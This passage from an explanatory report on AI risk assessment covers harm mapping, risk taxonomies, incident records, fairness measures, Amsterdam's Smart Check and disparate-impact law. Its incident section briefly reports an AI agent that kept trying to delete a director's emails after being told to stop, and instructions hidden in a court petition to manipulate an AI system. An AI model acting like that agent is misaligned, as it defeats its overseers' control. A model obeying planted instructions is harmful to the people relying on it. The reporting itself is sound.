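Sharing the work would partly answer this objection. The developer could give every office the same evidence on accuracy and security, and the offices could agree on common questions. Each office would then have to investigate only local facts, such as staffing and payment rules. US federal agencies already have to assess individual uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, a requirement that began under President Biden and continued under President Trump. This suggests that large organisations can assess uses individually, but it doesn't show that the assessments reduce harm. The work involved is a good reason to keep the assessment of the email assistant short, but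 a weak reason to skip a full assessment of a score that can stop someone's income.

### From a use to a list of harms

The assessor uses the description to follow one claim from start to finish and looks for what could go wrong at each step. The income data may be out of date. The score may be wrong, or it may rest on something the office has no right to consider. The letter about the stopped payment may go to an old address. An investigator may fall ill, so that a six-week investigation takes twelve. The final decision may be correct but come too late to prevent an eviction.

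Each entry on the list should state who suffers, what happens to them and how the use leads to it. For example, "Claimants with irregular wages lose payments more often because their reported income changes every month" is specific enough for the assessor to know which records to compare, whereas "bias" is too vague to investigate.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* classifies the causes of a risk by whether an AI or a human was responsible, whether the result was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. An assessor who has listed only accidental errors by the deployed model could use the other combinations to find further risks. These might include an investigator who deliberately targets a neighbour, or a developer who trained the model on cases from a single district.

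General lists of AI risks are a poor starting point, but they are useful next, to catch omissions. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report a common criticism that such lists are too general to apply directly, because each place of use has its own norms and values. The assessor can cross out entries that cannot arise in this use, such as sexual images from a tool that only ranks claims. An entry being hard to measure is not a good reason to cross it out. The assessor should record each deletion and the reason for it, so that others can revisit it if the use changes.

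### Two general lists compared

An assessor could use the Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which lists twelve risks. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency released it in July 2024 to help organisations identify the risks of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Another option is the MIT AI Risk Repository, which covers AI of all kinds. Slattery (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, describes it as a living database of 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. The repository sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

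| Risk in NIST's profile | Closest MIT subdomains |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons information | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (4.3); dangerous capabilities (7.2) |
| Confabulation (false output stated with confidence) | False or misleading information (3.1) |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Exposure to toxic content (1.2) |
| Data privacy | Compromise of privacy (2.1) |
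| Environmental impacts | Environmental harm (6.6) |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Unfair discrimination (1.1); unequal performance across groups (1.3) |
| Human-AI configuration (how people and AI work together) | Overreliance (5.1); loss of human agency (5.2) |
| Information integrity | Loss of consensus reality (3.2); disinformation and influence (4.1) |
| Information security | Security vulnerabilities and attacks (2.2); cyberattacks (4.3) |
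| Intellectual property | No subdomain of its own |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Exposure to toxic content (1.2); fraud and targeted manipulation (4.2) |
| Value chain and component integration | No subdomain of its own |

Only one of NIST's twelve risks, information security, is mainly about security. It covers both attacks on AI systems and attacks that people carry out with AI. In the MIT list, one of the 24 subdomains (2.2) is mainly about the security of AI systems, and another (4.3) covers cyberattacks made with AI, along with weapons.

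A broader count would include every heading that partly concerns security. NIST's total would rise to three of twelve if it included data privacy and the value chain, because leaks and tampered components can both be security failures. MIT's would rise to five of 24 if it included privacy leaks, cyberattacks made with AI, dangerous capabilities such as hacking, and weaknesses that arise when several AI agents interact. Security therefore accounts for 4% to 25% of the headings, depending on the list and the counting method. These percentages do not measure how much harm security failures cause, because one heading may matter far more than another.

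The lists also have different gaps. Only NIST's profile lists intellectual property separately. Only the MIT list has headings for inequality and job quality, the concentration of power, and competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems. Neither has a heading for the harm to an honest claimant who goes six weeks without money because of a payment rule. An assessor could easily miss that harm by working through either list, but would find it by following the claim.

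### What incident records add

Records of past incidents can show whether similar harm has happened elsewhere. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026 into ten groups.

| Group | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and civic influence | 25 |
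| Errors in legal filings, journalism and other formal records | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual abuse and intimate images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or other personal risks | 11 |
| AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse | 11 |
| Public authorities, civil rights and automated decisions | 8 |
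| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

The group that includes cybersecurity has 11 of the 148 incidents, or about 7%, and not all involved an attacker. In one, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta director's emails despite commands to stop. In another, similar to the CV with white text, someone reportedly hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court in order to manipulate an AI system called Galileu.

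Atherton warns against using the groups to measure how often harms occur. Editors can add an incident to the database long after it happened, and the numbers partly reflect what they chose to research. For example, the 2026 batch has many incidents from Kosovo because Atherton noticed reports of manipulated election media there and searched back through local coverage. The search preserved cases that the foreign press had largely ignored, but the high count doesn't mean that Kosovo has unusually many incidents.

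Journalists are also much less likely to hear about some kinds of harm. The victim of a voice-cloning scam usually discovers the fraud, but a claimant whose payments stop may never learn that a score was involved. Thompson notes that most harms from AI go unreported. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the same database by the MIT domains, shows at most three socioeconomic and environmental incidents in any year. This low count is weak evidence that such harms are rare, because a gradual loss of decent jobs has no single event to report.

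Incident totals also depend heavily on the method of counting. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a news-based monitor that lists about 17,000 incidents and hazards, while the AI Incident Database had reached number 1,618 by the end of July. Booth (2026) wrote in *TIME* that reports of AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Wider use of AI, more harm and more press attention could each have contributed to the rise. The OECD observes that incidents have recently fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to receive more coverage.

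Records are even less reliable for judging severity. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, conventionally called "fair", on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few for a precise figure, but an assessor would be wise to use incident records mainly to find possible harms, and other sources to estimate their likelihood and severity.

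### The dispute over NIST's framework

Some of the harms on these lists are politically contested in the United States. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. The instruction concerns the framework itself, and NIST's summary of the instruction does not mention the Generative AI Profile. But three of the profile's twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) cover closely related subjects.

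The plan presents the change as a defence of free speech, and adds that AI bought by the federal government should be objective and free of social agendas. The concern is reasonable, because people disagree about what counts as misinformation, and a developer that wants government contracts might train its models to avoid lawful but unpopular opinions. Supporters can also point out that the framework is voluntary, so companies can still examine any harm they like.

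The main argument for keeping the references is that removing them does not remove the harms. If the benefits office stops payments to one ethnic group twice as often as to another without good reason, dropping a term from a federal document does not help those claimants. Large companies with their own specialists would probably look for the problem anyway, but a small office that uses the framework as its checklist might not. The instruction also groups quite different things under a few political labels. For example, a chatbot that gives a claimant the wrong deadline is spreading false information, but correcting the deadline does not censor anyone.

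One of the framework's DEI references concerns the people who assess the risks. The govern function recommends that organisations prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they map, measure and manage risks. The theory is that people with different backgrounds and expertise notice different problems, which researchers can test whatever they think of DEI programmes.

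NIST still describes the revised framework as in progress, and its slides *Artificial Intelligence Update* (27 March 2026) list it under "Looking Ahead", so the 2023 version is the one to use for now. An assessor who describes each harm in a concrete sentence about claimants, payments or deadlines would have little to rewrite if the revision dropped the labels.

### Consulting the people affected

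People affected by a system can identify harms that general lists miss. The benefits office could interview claimants who have lost payments before, and welfare advisers, who see many such cases. It could show claimants a draft of the letter saying that a payment has been stopped and ask what they would do if they received it. It could also read past complaints and appeals, which would take no extra time from claimants.

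If the office asks claimants after it has signed the contract, it can change the wording of the letter but perhaps not the plan. Claimants may hesitate to criticise the body that pays them, so an independent organisation could run the interviews and remove names from the answers. The office should pay people for their time and tell them what it changed. Even then, those who take part may differ from those who are too ill or too busy, or who don't speak the language well.

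Kennedy and colleagues describe three attempts to involve the public in testing AI. In the first, which NIST helped to run in autumn 2024, any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. They tried to make three language models fail in everyday tasks, for instance by getting a meal planner to give harmful food advice. Testers for the second were chosen from the 30 highest scorers in the first. They attacked office software and judged how useful NIST's Generative AI Profile was as a guide for the work. The third, run with a Singapore government agency, tested for bias across nine countries and their languages.

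Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises can cover harms that in-house teams overlook, because developers tend to rely on their own categories and their teams are often too uniform. The exercises show that public testing on this scale is feasible, but they are weaker evidence that it finds harms experts miss, because the paper doesn't count such harms. The participants also acted as red teams, which is a different task from describing how a decision would affect their own lives.

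Two other cases suggest that people close to a harm can see it sooner, though this evidence is indirect because neither case was a consultation before deployment. Local reporting in Kosovo contained incidents that the international press had barely noticed. Early feedback from ChatGPT users helped OpenAI recognise within days a problem that its launch tests had missed.

Experts and affected people may also disagree about which harms deserve attention. Thompson reports that more than 270 experts rated AI risks over the next five years. Their top three were cyberattacks and weapons, dangerous capabilities, and competition that leads companies to cut corners on safety. Their severity scale counts a financial loss between $10,000 and $1 million as "minor". If the benefit is worth $100 a week, the 1,600 honest claimants who go six weeks without it miss $960,000 in total. That falls within the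 "minor" range, but a claimant would be unlikely to call six weeks without income minor. If the office later repays them in full, the final financial loss is close to zero, even for a family that was evicted in the meantime. However, the scale rates physical and intangible harm separately, and it suits global risks better than a single office.

A direct test of consultation would be fairly simple. The office could ask experts and claimants to list harms separately, then have someone merge the lists without knowing who wrote which entry. Suppose the experts name 20 harms, the claimants name 15, and 9 appear on both lists. The claimants have added 6 harms that the experts missed, for a combined total of 26. A method that biologists use to estimate animal populations also gives a rough idea of how many harms both groups missed:

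Estimated total = (20 × 15) / 9 ≈ 33

This suggests that about 7 harms are still missing. The formula assumes that every harm is equally likely to be found and that the two groups find harms independently. In practice, both groups tend to find the obvious harms, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

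## Discrimination

An AI system can discriminate on purpose or by accident. An employer that set its hiring tool to reject women would be discriminating on purpose. If the tool instead rejected everyone with a long career gap, it might turn away more women than men, because more women take time off to care for relatives. American lawyers call this second kind disparate impact. It occurs when a rule or system looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group (people who share a legally protected trait) without adequate justification. What counts as adequate depends on the context. In hiring, the specific needs of a business or profession may justify an unequal effect, according to *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, by fourteen state attorneys general.

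### How a system discriminates without an attack

Discrimination often starts with the labels, the records of which past cases counted as successes. A hiring tool trained on the decisions of prejudiced recruiters would reproduce their prejudice. The developer may not notice, because the tool looks accurate when tested against those same decisions.

Deleting ethnicity or sex from the data does not prevent discrimination, because other facts can act as proxies that reveal a protected trait indirectly. Rotterdam's welfare fraud algorithm ranked people on their clothing and their fluency in Dutch, according to *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom. Fluency in Dutch is a strong clue to where someone grew up. But it can also be relevant to a decision, such as hiring someone to answer the phone, so an assessor can't simply remove every fact that correlates with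 a protected trait.

A model also learns less about groups with few past cases. Suppose 30% of past applicants in a group were qualified. An estimate of that share has a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points if it is based on 5,000 records, and about 13 points if it is based on 50. With so few examples, the tool might never learn that a foreign lorry licence is as good as a domestic one.

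Even fair scores can lead to unfair decisions, depending on how staff use them. Recruiters might advance 200 applications a year that scored below the cut-off, including 190 from group A because the recruiters recognise the names of the schools. The scores would not change, but group B would have a worse chance of an interview.

The Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which several US agencies issued under President Biden, gave a similar list of causes that also included opacity. When nobody can see how a model works, even its developer may struggle to tell whether it is fair.

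### Measuring the difference between groups

The employer can look for these problems by comparing the tool's results for the two groups. It knows whom the tool shortlisted, but it doesn't know how many qualified people the tool missed, because nobody assessed the other 8,000 applicants. To estimate this number, experts could read a random sample of those applications from each group without seeing the scores. Suppose they read 400 from each group and find 53 qualified people in group A and 91 in group B. This suggests that the tool missed about 600 qualified people in group A and 800 in group B.

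With the shortlist added, the made-up figures are complete. Group A has 6,000 applicants, of whom 1,800 are qualified. The employer's tool shortlisted 1,500 of them, including 1,200 qualified people. Group B has 4,000 applicants, of whom 1,200 are qualified, and the tool shortlisted 500, including 400 qualified people.

| Measure | Meaning in this example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants who are shortlisted | 1,500 / 6,000 = 25% | 500 / 4,000 = 12.5% |
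| Precision | Share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified | 1,200 / 1,500 = 80% | 400 / 500 = 80% |
| True positive rate | Share of qualified applicants who are shortlisted | 1,200 / 1,800 = 67% | 400 / 1,200 = 33% |
| False positive rate | Share of unqualified applicants who are shortlisted | 300 / 4,200 = 7.1% | 100 / 2,800 = 3.6% |

A qualified applicant from group A is twice as likely to be shortlisted as a qualified applicant from group B, and the same is true of unqualified applicants. A recruiter who saw only the shortlist would notice nothing wrong, because four in five of the people on it from each group are qualified.

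US employers often start with the four-fifths rule from the 1978 federal guidelines. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, regulators generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 12.5 / 25 = 0.50, so the tool fails. The rule is only a rough screen. If an employer hired 5 of 10 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio would be 0.60, but a difference of two hires could easily be chance. The rule also ignores qualifications, so an employer could pass it by shortlisting unqualified people from group B, which would not help the 800 qualified people the tool missed.

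The employer cannot explain this gap by a difference in qualifications, because 30% of each group is qualified. A tool with the same overall precision could shortlist 1,200 people from group A, 960 of them qualified, and 800 from group B, 640 of them qualified. All four measures would then be equal across the groups, and the shortlist would include 240 more qualified people from group B than it does now.

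### Why some measures conflict

Equality on all four measures is usually impossible when the groups have different base rates. A group's base rate, p, is the share of its members for whom the predicted fact is true, such as being qualified or having made a mistake on a claim. Let N be the size of the group, TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates, and PPV the precision (short for "positive predictive value"). Then:

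True positives = N × p × TPR

False positives = true positives × (1 − PPV)/PPV

FPR = false positives / (N × (1 − p))

The second line holds because precision fixes the ratio of wrong flags to right ones. At a precision of 20%, for example, there are four wrong flags for every right one. Substituting the first two lines into the third gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are a model whose flags are never wrong and one that finds no true cases.

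In the benefits office, the model flags 2,000 of 20,000 claims, and 400 of the flagged claims contain errors. Suppose the claimants fall into two groups of 10,000, C and D, with error rates of 6% and 2%. The model finds half of the errors in each group, and its precision is 20% in both.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors | 600 | 200 |
| Errors the model finds | 300 | 100 |
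| Claims flagged | 1,500 | 500 |
| Honest claimants flagged | 1,200 of 9,400 (12.8%) | 400 of 9,800 (4.1%) |

An honest claimant in group C is three times as likely to lose six weeks of payments as an honest claimant in group D. The office could equalise the two rates by flagging another 851 honest people from group D, but this would help nobody in group C, and precision for group D would fall to about 7%. It could instead flag fewer people from group C, but would then probably miss more of that group's errors.

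Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), after a dispute over COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, the score had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23% of white defendants. The developer replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required a score to mean the same thing in each group, and the average score to be equal across groups, both among people who had the predicted outcome and among those who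 didn't. A score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect.

Developers can misuse these results to excuse any gap between groups. Some gap must exist when base rates differ, but the gap in a real system may be much larger than necessary. The base rates may also be wrong. If the office used to check group C's claims more thoroughly, it would have recorded more errors in that group even if both groups made the same number.

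An assessor therefore has to choose which measure matters most for each use. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, argues that there is no single right answer, because the choice depends on the kind of society people want. The consequences of each mistake can still narrow the choice. In the benefits office, a false positive costs an honest person six weeks of income, which is a strong reason to compare false positive rates. In hiring, the main harm falls on qualified people who miss the shortlist, so the true positive rate is more useful.

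### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to make this choice for Smart Check, a model that picked out which new welfare applications the city should investigate. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* obtained several versions of the model through a public records request. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) contains their joint account, and Lighthouse's *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* contains the detailed figures.

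When Amsterdam investigates a welfare application, officials can request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home without notice, and payments may be late in the meantime. According to figures from a city adviser, more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

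The model was an explainable boosting machine, which lets people see how each fact contributes to a score. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model recommended an investigation for any application that scored above 0.56, and an enforcement officer then checked whether the case merited one. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, a different employee made the final decision on the benefit. The city also trained staff not to trust the score too much.

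The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. The city admitted that its staff's labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the model could learn the staff's prejudices. The past cases were also unrepresentative, because more than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The city consulted widely. Its data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte, among others, approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates, opposed it. The council's objections led the city to use fewer facts about applicants and to stop using age, but in March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

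#### The first model and the reweighting

To judge fairness, the city compared the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. This "false positive share" measures how the burden of needless investigations falls on different groups. The city rejected the false discovery rate (the share of flags that are wrong, or 100% minus precision) because it considered it too focused on efficiency. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show that the assessment of fairness depends heavily on which measure is used.

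| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply base rates of about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, so some conflict between the measures was unavoidable.

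The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

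The team then changed how much each past case counted in training, a technique called reweighting. It gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one among the cases that had merited investigation. It did the reverse for cases that had not. This weakened the statistical link between a non-Western background and errors, so the retrained model was less likely to learn it.

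In the tests, reweighting made the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, and internal testing showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. However, the gap in false discovery rates grew, as did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants that the city had not examined.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equality between broad groups could hide discrimination against smaller ones. For example, out of 100 honest people in each group, a model might wrongly flag 20 Dutch men, 10 Dutch women, 10 migrant men and 20 migrant women. It would then flag 15% of men, women, Dutch people and migrants alike, but migrant women would be twice as likely as Dutch women to face a needless investigation.

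#### The pilot

In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences. (Lighthouse reports that the pilot ran from June to August, while the city's register lists April to July.) The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The table shows whom each process was more likely to flag wrongly.

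| | Caseworkers | Original model | Reweighted model in tests | Reweighted model in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Almost equal | Dutch |
| By sex | Women | Men | Men | Women |
| By parenthood | Not examined | Parents | Parents, by a wider margin | Parents |

The model also failed at its main task. It led to more investigations, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse suggests that the cut-off was too low, because the model was trained on data in which more than half of the cases merited investigation. The city could have raised the cut-off fairly easily, but a low cut-off would not explain why the bias had changed direction.

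The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain, partly because accounts of the pilot conflict. The joint account describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse's methodology, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city would have had only earlier results to compare against. Privacy law also prevented Lighthouse from seeing individual records, so it relied on totals calculated by the city, which could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

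The pilot was also small. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate among women would mean that it wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in six. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence that the city had not shown the model to be fair than that the model was biased against women.

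The project's manager, Paul de Koning, similarly said the city could not "definitely" state that the model was not discriminating, and he wanted about 12 more months to improve it. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot instead. He later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

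Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose bias had helped motivate the project. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was uneasy that the city was choosing a process it also knew to be biased. Others questioned the purpose of the project. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. Hilde Weerts, a researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

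Smart Check shows that a fairness result from old data may not hold in real use. The city had chosen a fairness measure, tested for bias, corrected the bias and tested again, but the correction did not carry over to new applicants. The city discovered this only because it kept measuring after the launch, and it was willing to stop using the system.

### Language models that screen CVs

Researchers often test language models for bias by giving them CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan did this in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), with three models that match CVs to job descriptions. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of the tests, and names associated with women in only 11.1%.

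In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks asked commercial and open-weight chatbots which job applicants to interview. In earlier, simpler tests, an instruction not to discriminate had seemed to remove bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12% between groups.

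The two studies tested different kinds of system, so their results do not contradict each other. Both also used older models than those on sale in late 2026. An employer therefore can't infer from either study whom its own tool will favour. It would have to test that tool with its own instructions and job descriptions, and repeat the test when the developer changes the model.

Tests with swapped names also miss some forms of discrimination. If both copies of a CV show a five-year career gap, the tool will mark both down, and the test will show no difference. The employer also needs the group figures to find out whether the penalty for career gaps falls mainly on women.

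### Facebook's job adverts

Discrimination can also begin before anyone applies for a job. The campaign group Global Witness placed job adverts on Facebook without targeting either sex, so the platform's algorithm determined who saw them. Napolitano reports that in France, women made up 93% of the people who saw an advert for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job adverts was discriminatory, and France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October.

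Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French decision. It argued that its algorithms are designed to show adverts to the people most interested in them, much as a sports brand would advertise in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one. This is reasonable for products such as running shoes, and it gets advertisers more clicks for their money. But a job advert also offers an opportunity, and a woman who would like to be a mechanic can't respond to an advert she never sees. If the algorithm learns from past clicks, it may also continue to show such adverts to few women, because women who rarely see them have few chances to click on them.

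An employer that examined only its own applicants would miss a skew in who saw its job adverts. Suppose an advert for mechanics' jobs reaches hardly any women, and 94 men and 6 women apply. If the employer shortlists half of each group, the selection ratio is a perfect 1.0. An assessor who examines the whole hiring process would also ask where the employer advertised and who saw the adverts.

### The dispute over disparate impact

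The French and Dutch decisions did not depend on anyone at Meta wanting to exclude women. The US federal government is moving away from this approach, which US law calls disparate impact. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, a disparate impact case has traditionally had three steps. Applicants must first show that a specific practice caused a significant statistical gap. The employer must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. If it does, the applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

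President Trump told federal agencies in April 2025 to stop prioritising disparate impact cases. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the government on the law, concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The commission (EEOC) is the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. According to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026), the office objects that the guidelines can make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of their likely intent, and that this pressures them to take race into account. The office would limit liability to practices that show a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

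The office also proposes a stricter version of the three steps. Applicants would have to prove that the practice, not outside factors, caused the gap, and that any alternative they propose would serve the employer equally well. The employer would only have to show that its practice was rational or convenient for a valid purpose. Under this version, the hiring tool would probably survive a challenge, because 80% of its shortlist is qualified and the link to the job is plausible. Under the traditional version, group B's applicants would have a much better chance if they could point to a tool that served the employer equally well and missed fewer of them.

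Other federal decisions have moved in the same direction. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has given up disparate impact cases, saying they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make race-based decisions, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In October, the EEOC withdrew its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's (2026) *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. It has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid accidental discrimination in hiring, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. These are probably the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

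The government is also collecting less of the data that would reveal such gaps. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report their workers' race and sex to the EEOC every year. The commission voted 2–1 to end this requirement (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Its chair, Andrea Lucas, had argued that the reports might encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify their workforce. Critics replied that the agency would lose an important way to uncover patterns of discrimination (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*).

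The government's concern about race-based decisions has some merit. To reach a selection ratio of 0.80 with a shortlist of 2,000, the employer in the hiring example would need about 1,304 people from group A and 696 from group B. It could do this by adding 196 people from group B because of their ethnicity and removing 196 from group A. This would replace accidental discrimination with deliberate discrimination, yet the shortlist would pass the four-fifths rule.

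Defenders of disparate impact reply that the law requires employers to fix the practice rather than the numbers. An employer could, for instance, stop penalising career gaps for all applicants. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows adds that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. In such cases, applicants would find it very hard to prove intent. In an essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), the legal scholars Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that the Justice Department's opinion mischaracterises how the standard of proof works and misreads the statute.

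The attorneys general of fourteen states, including California, New York and Illinois, published their guidance on 17 September 2026. They maintain that disparate-impact liability remains law and that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite laws passed by Congress. They intend to keep enforcing these protections, which cover housing, lending, education and healthcare as well as employment, according to NFHA (2026), a fair housing group. Private lawsuits continue, including *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about hiring software, and New York City still requires bias audits of such tools.

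The federal retreat makes federal agencies less likely to act against an employer over accidental discrimination, but the tool still misses just as many qualified people. Whatever the courts decide, a risk assessment that examined only intentional discrimination would leave out the 800 people in group B.

### The draft European standard

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and welfare, to examine their data for bias before the systems are used. A technical standard, prEN 18283, is meant to explain how, but it is still a draft, which opened for public comment in October 2026.

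According to Napolitano, the current draft requires the developer to identify the groups at risk, starting from the traits listed in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, the developer must choose a measure, justify the choice, and, before testing begins, set the largest error it will tolerate. It must record all this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documents. The draft acknowledges that no system can do best on every measure at once, and it leaves the choice of measure to the developer.

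Setting the tolerance first makes it harder for a developer to run several comparisons and report the most flattering one. The draft also puts the burden on the developer to show that a system is acceptable. This matters most for small groups. A test that includes only 20 people from a minority may find no significant difference because the sample is too small to reveal one. Under the draft, such a result would not be enough to pass.

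Napolitano's main criticism is that applicants and claimants will not see the bias profile, which only developers and the authorities can see. A person rejected by a tool would not learn which measure the developer chose or how much error the developer accepted. Publishing every profile might help some people manipulate a system, but a short summary of the chosen measure and the results by group would reveal little that they could exploit.

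The draft requires tests of a system's data and output but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. Developers have a practical reason to prefer this, since they often can't see what happens after a customer installs their product. But Smart Check's bias reversed only in the pilot, which is a strong argument for making outcome tests compulsory, at least for deployers.

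## Wrong predictions and false information

A system can treat every group alike and still make too many errors to be usable. The benefits office's model might misjudge claims because it was trained on another region's records. The office's email assistant might give a claimant the wrong deadline for an appeal. A fraudster might use a similar model to write letters that appear to come from the office.

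Each of these problems needs a different test. The office can compare the model's predictions with what investigators later find, and grade the assistant's answers against the official rules. Neither test would reveal the fraud, because a model that writes a convincing fake letter has done what its user asked.

### Why a developer's accuracy figure may not carry over

Developers measure a model's accuracy on a particular group of people, with records kept in a certain way, over a limited period. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over time. A model that predicts well in one hospital therefore may not predict well in another.

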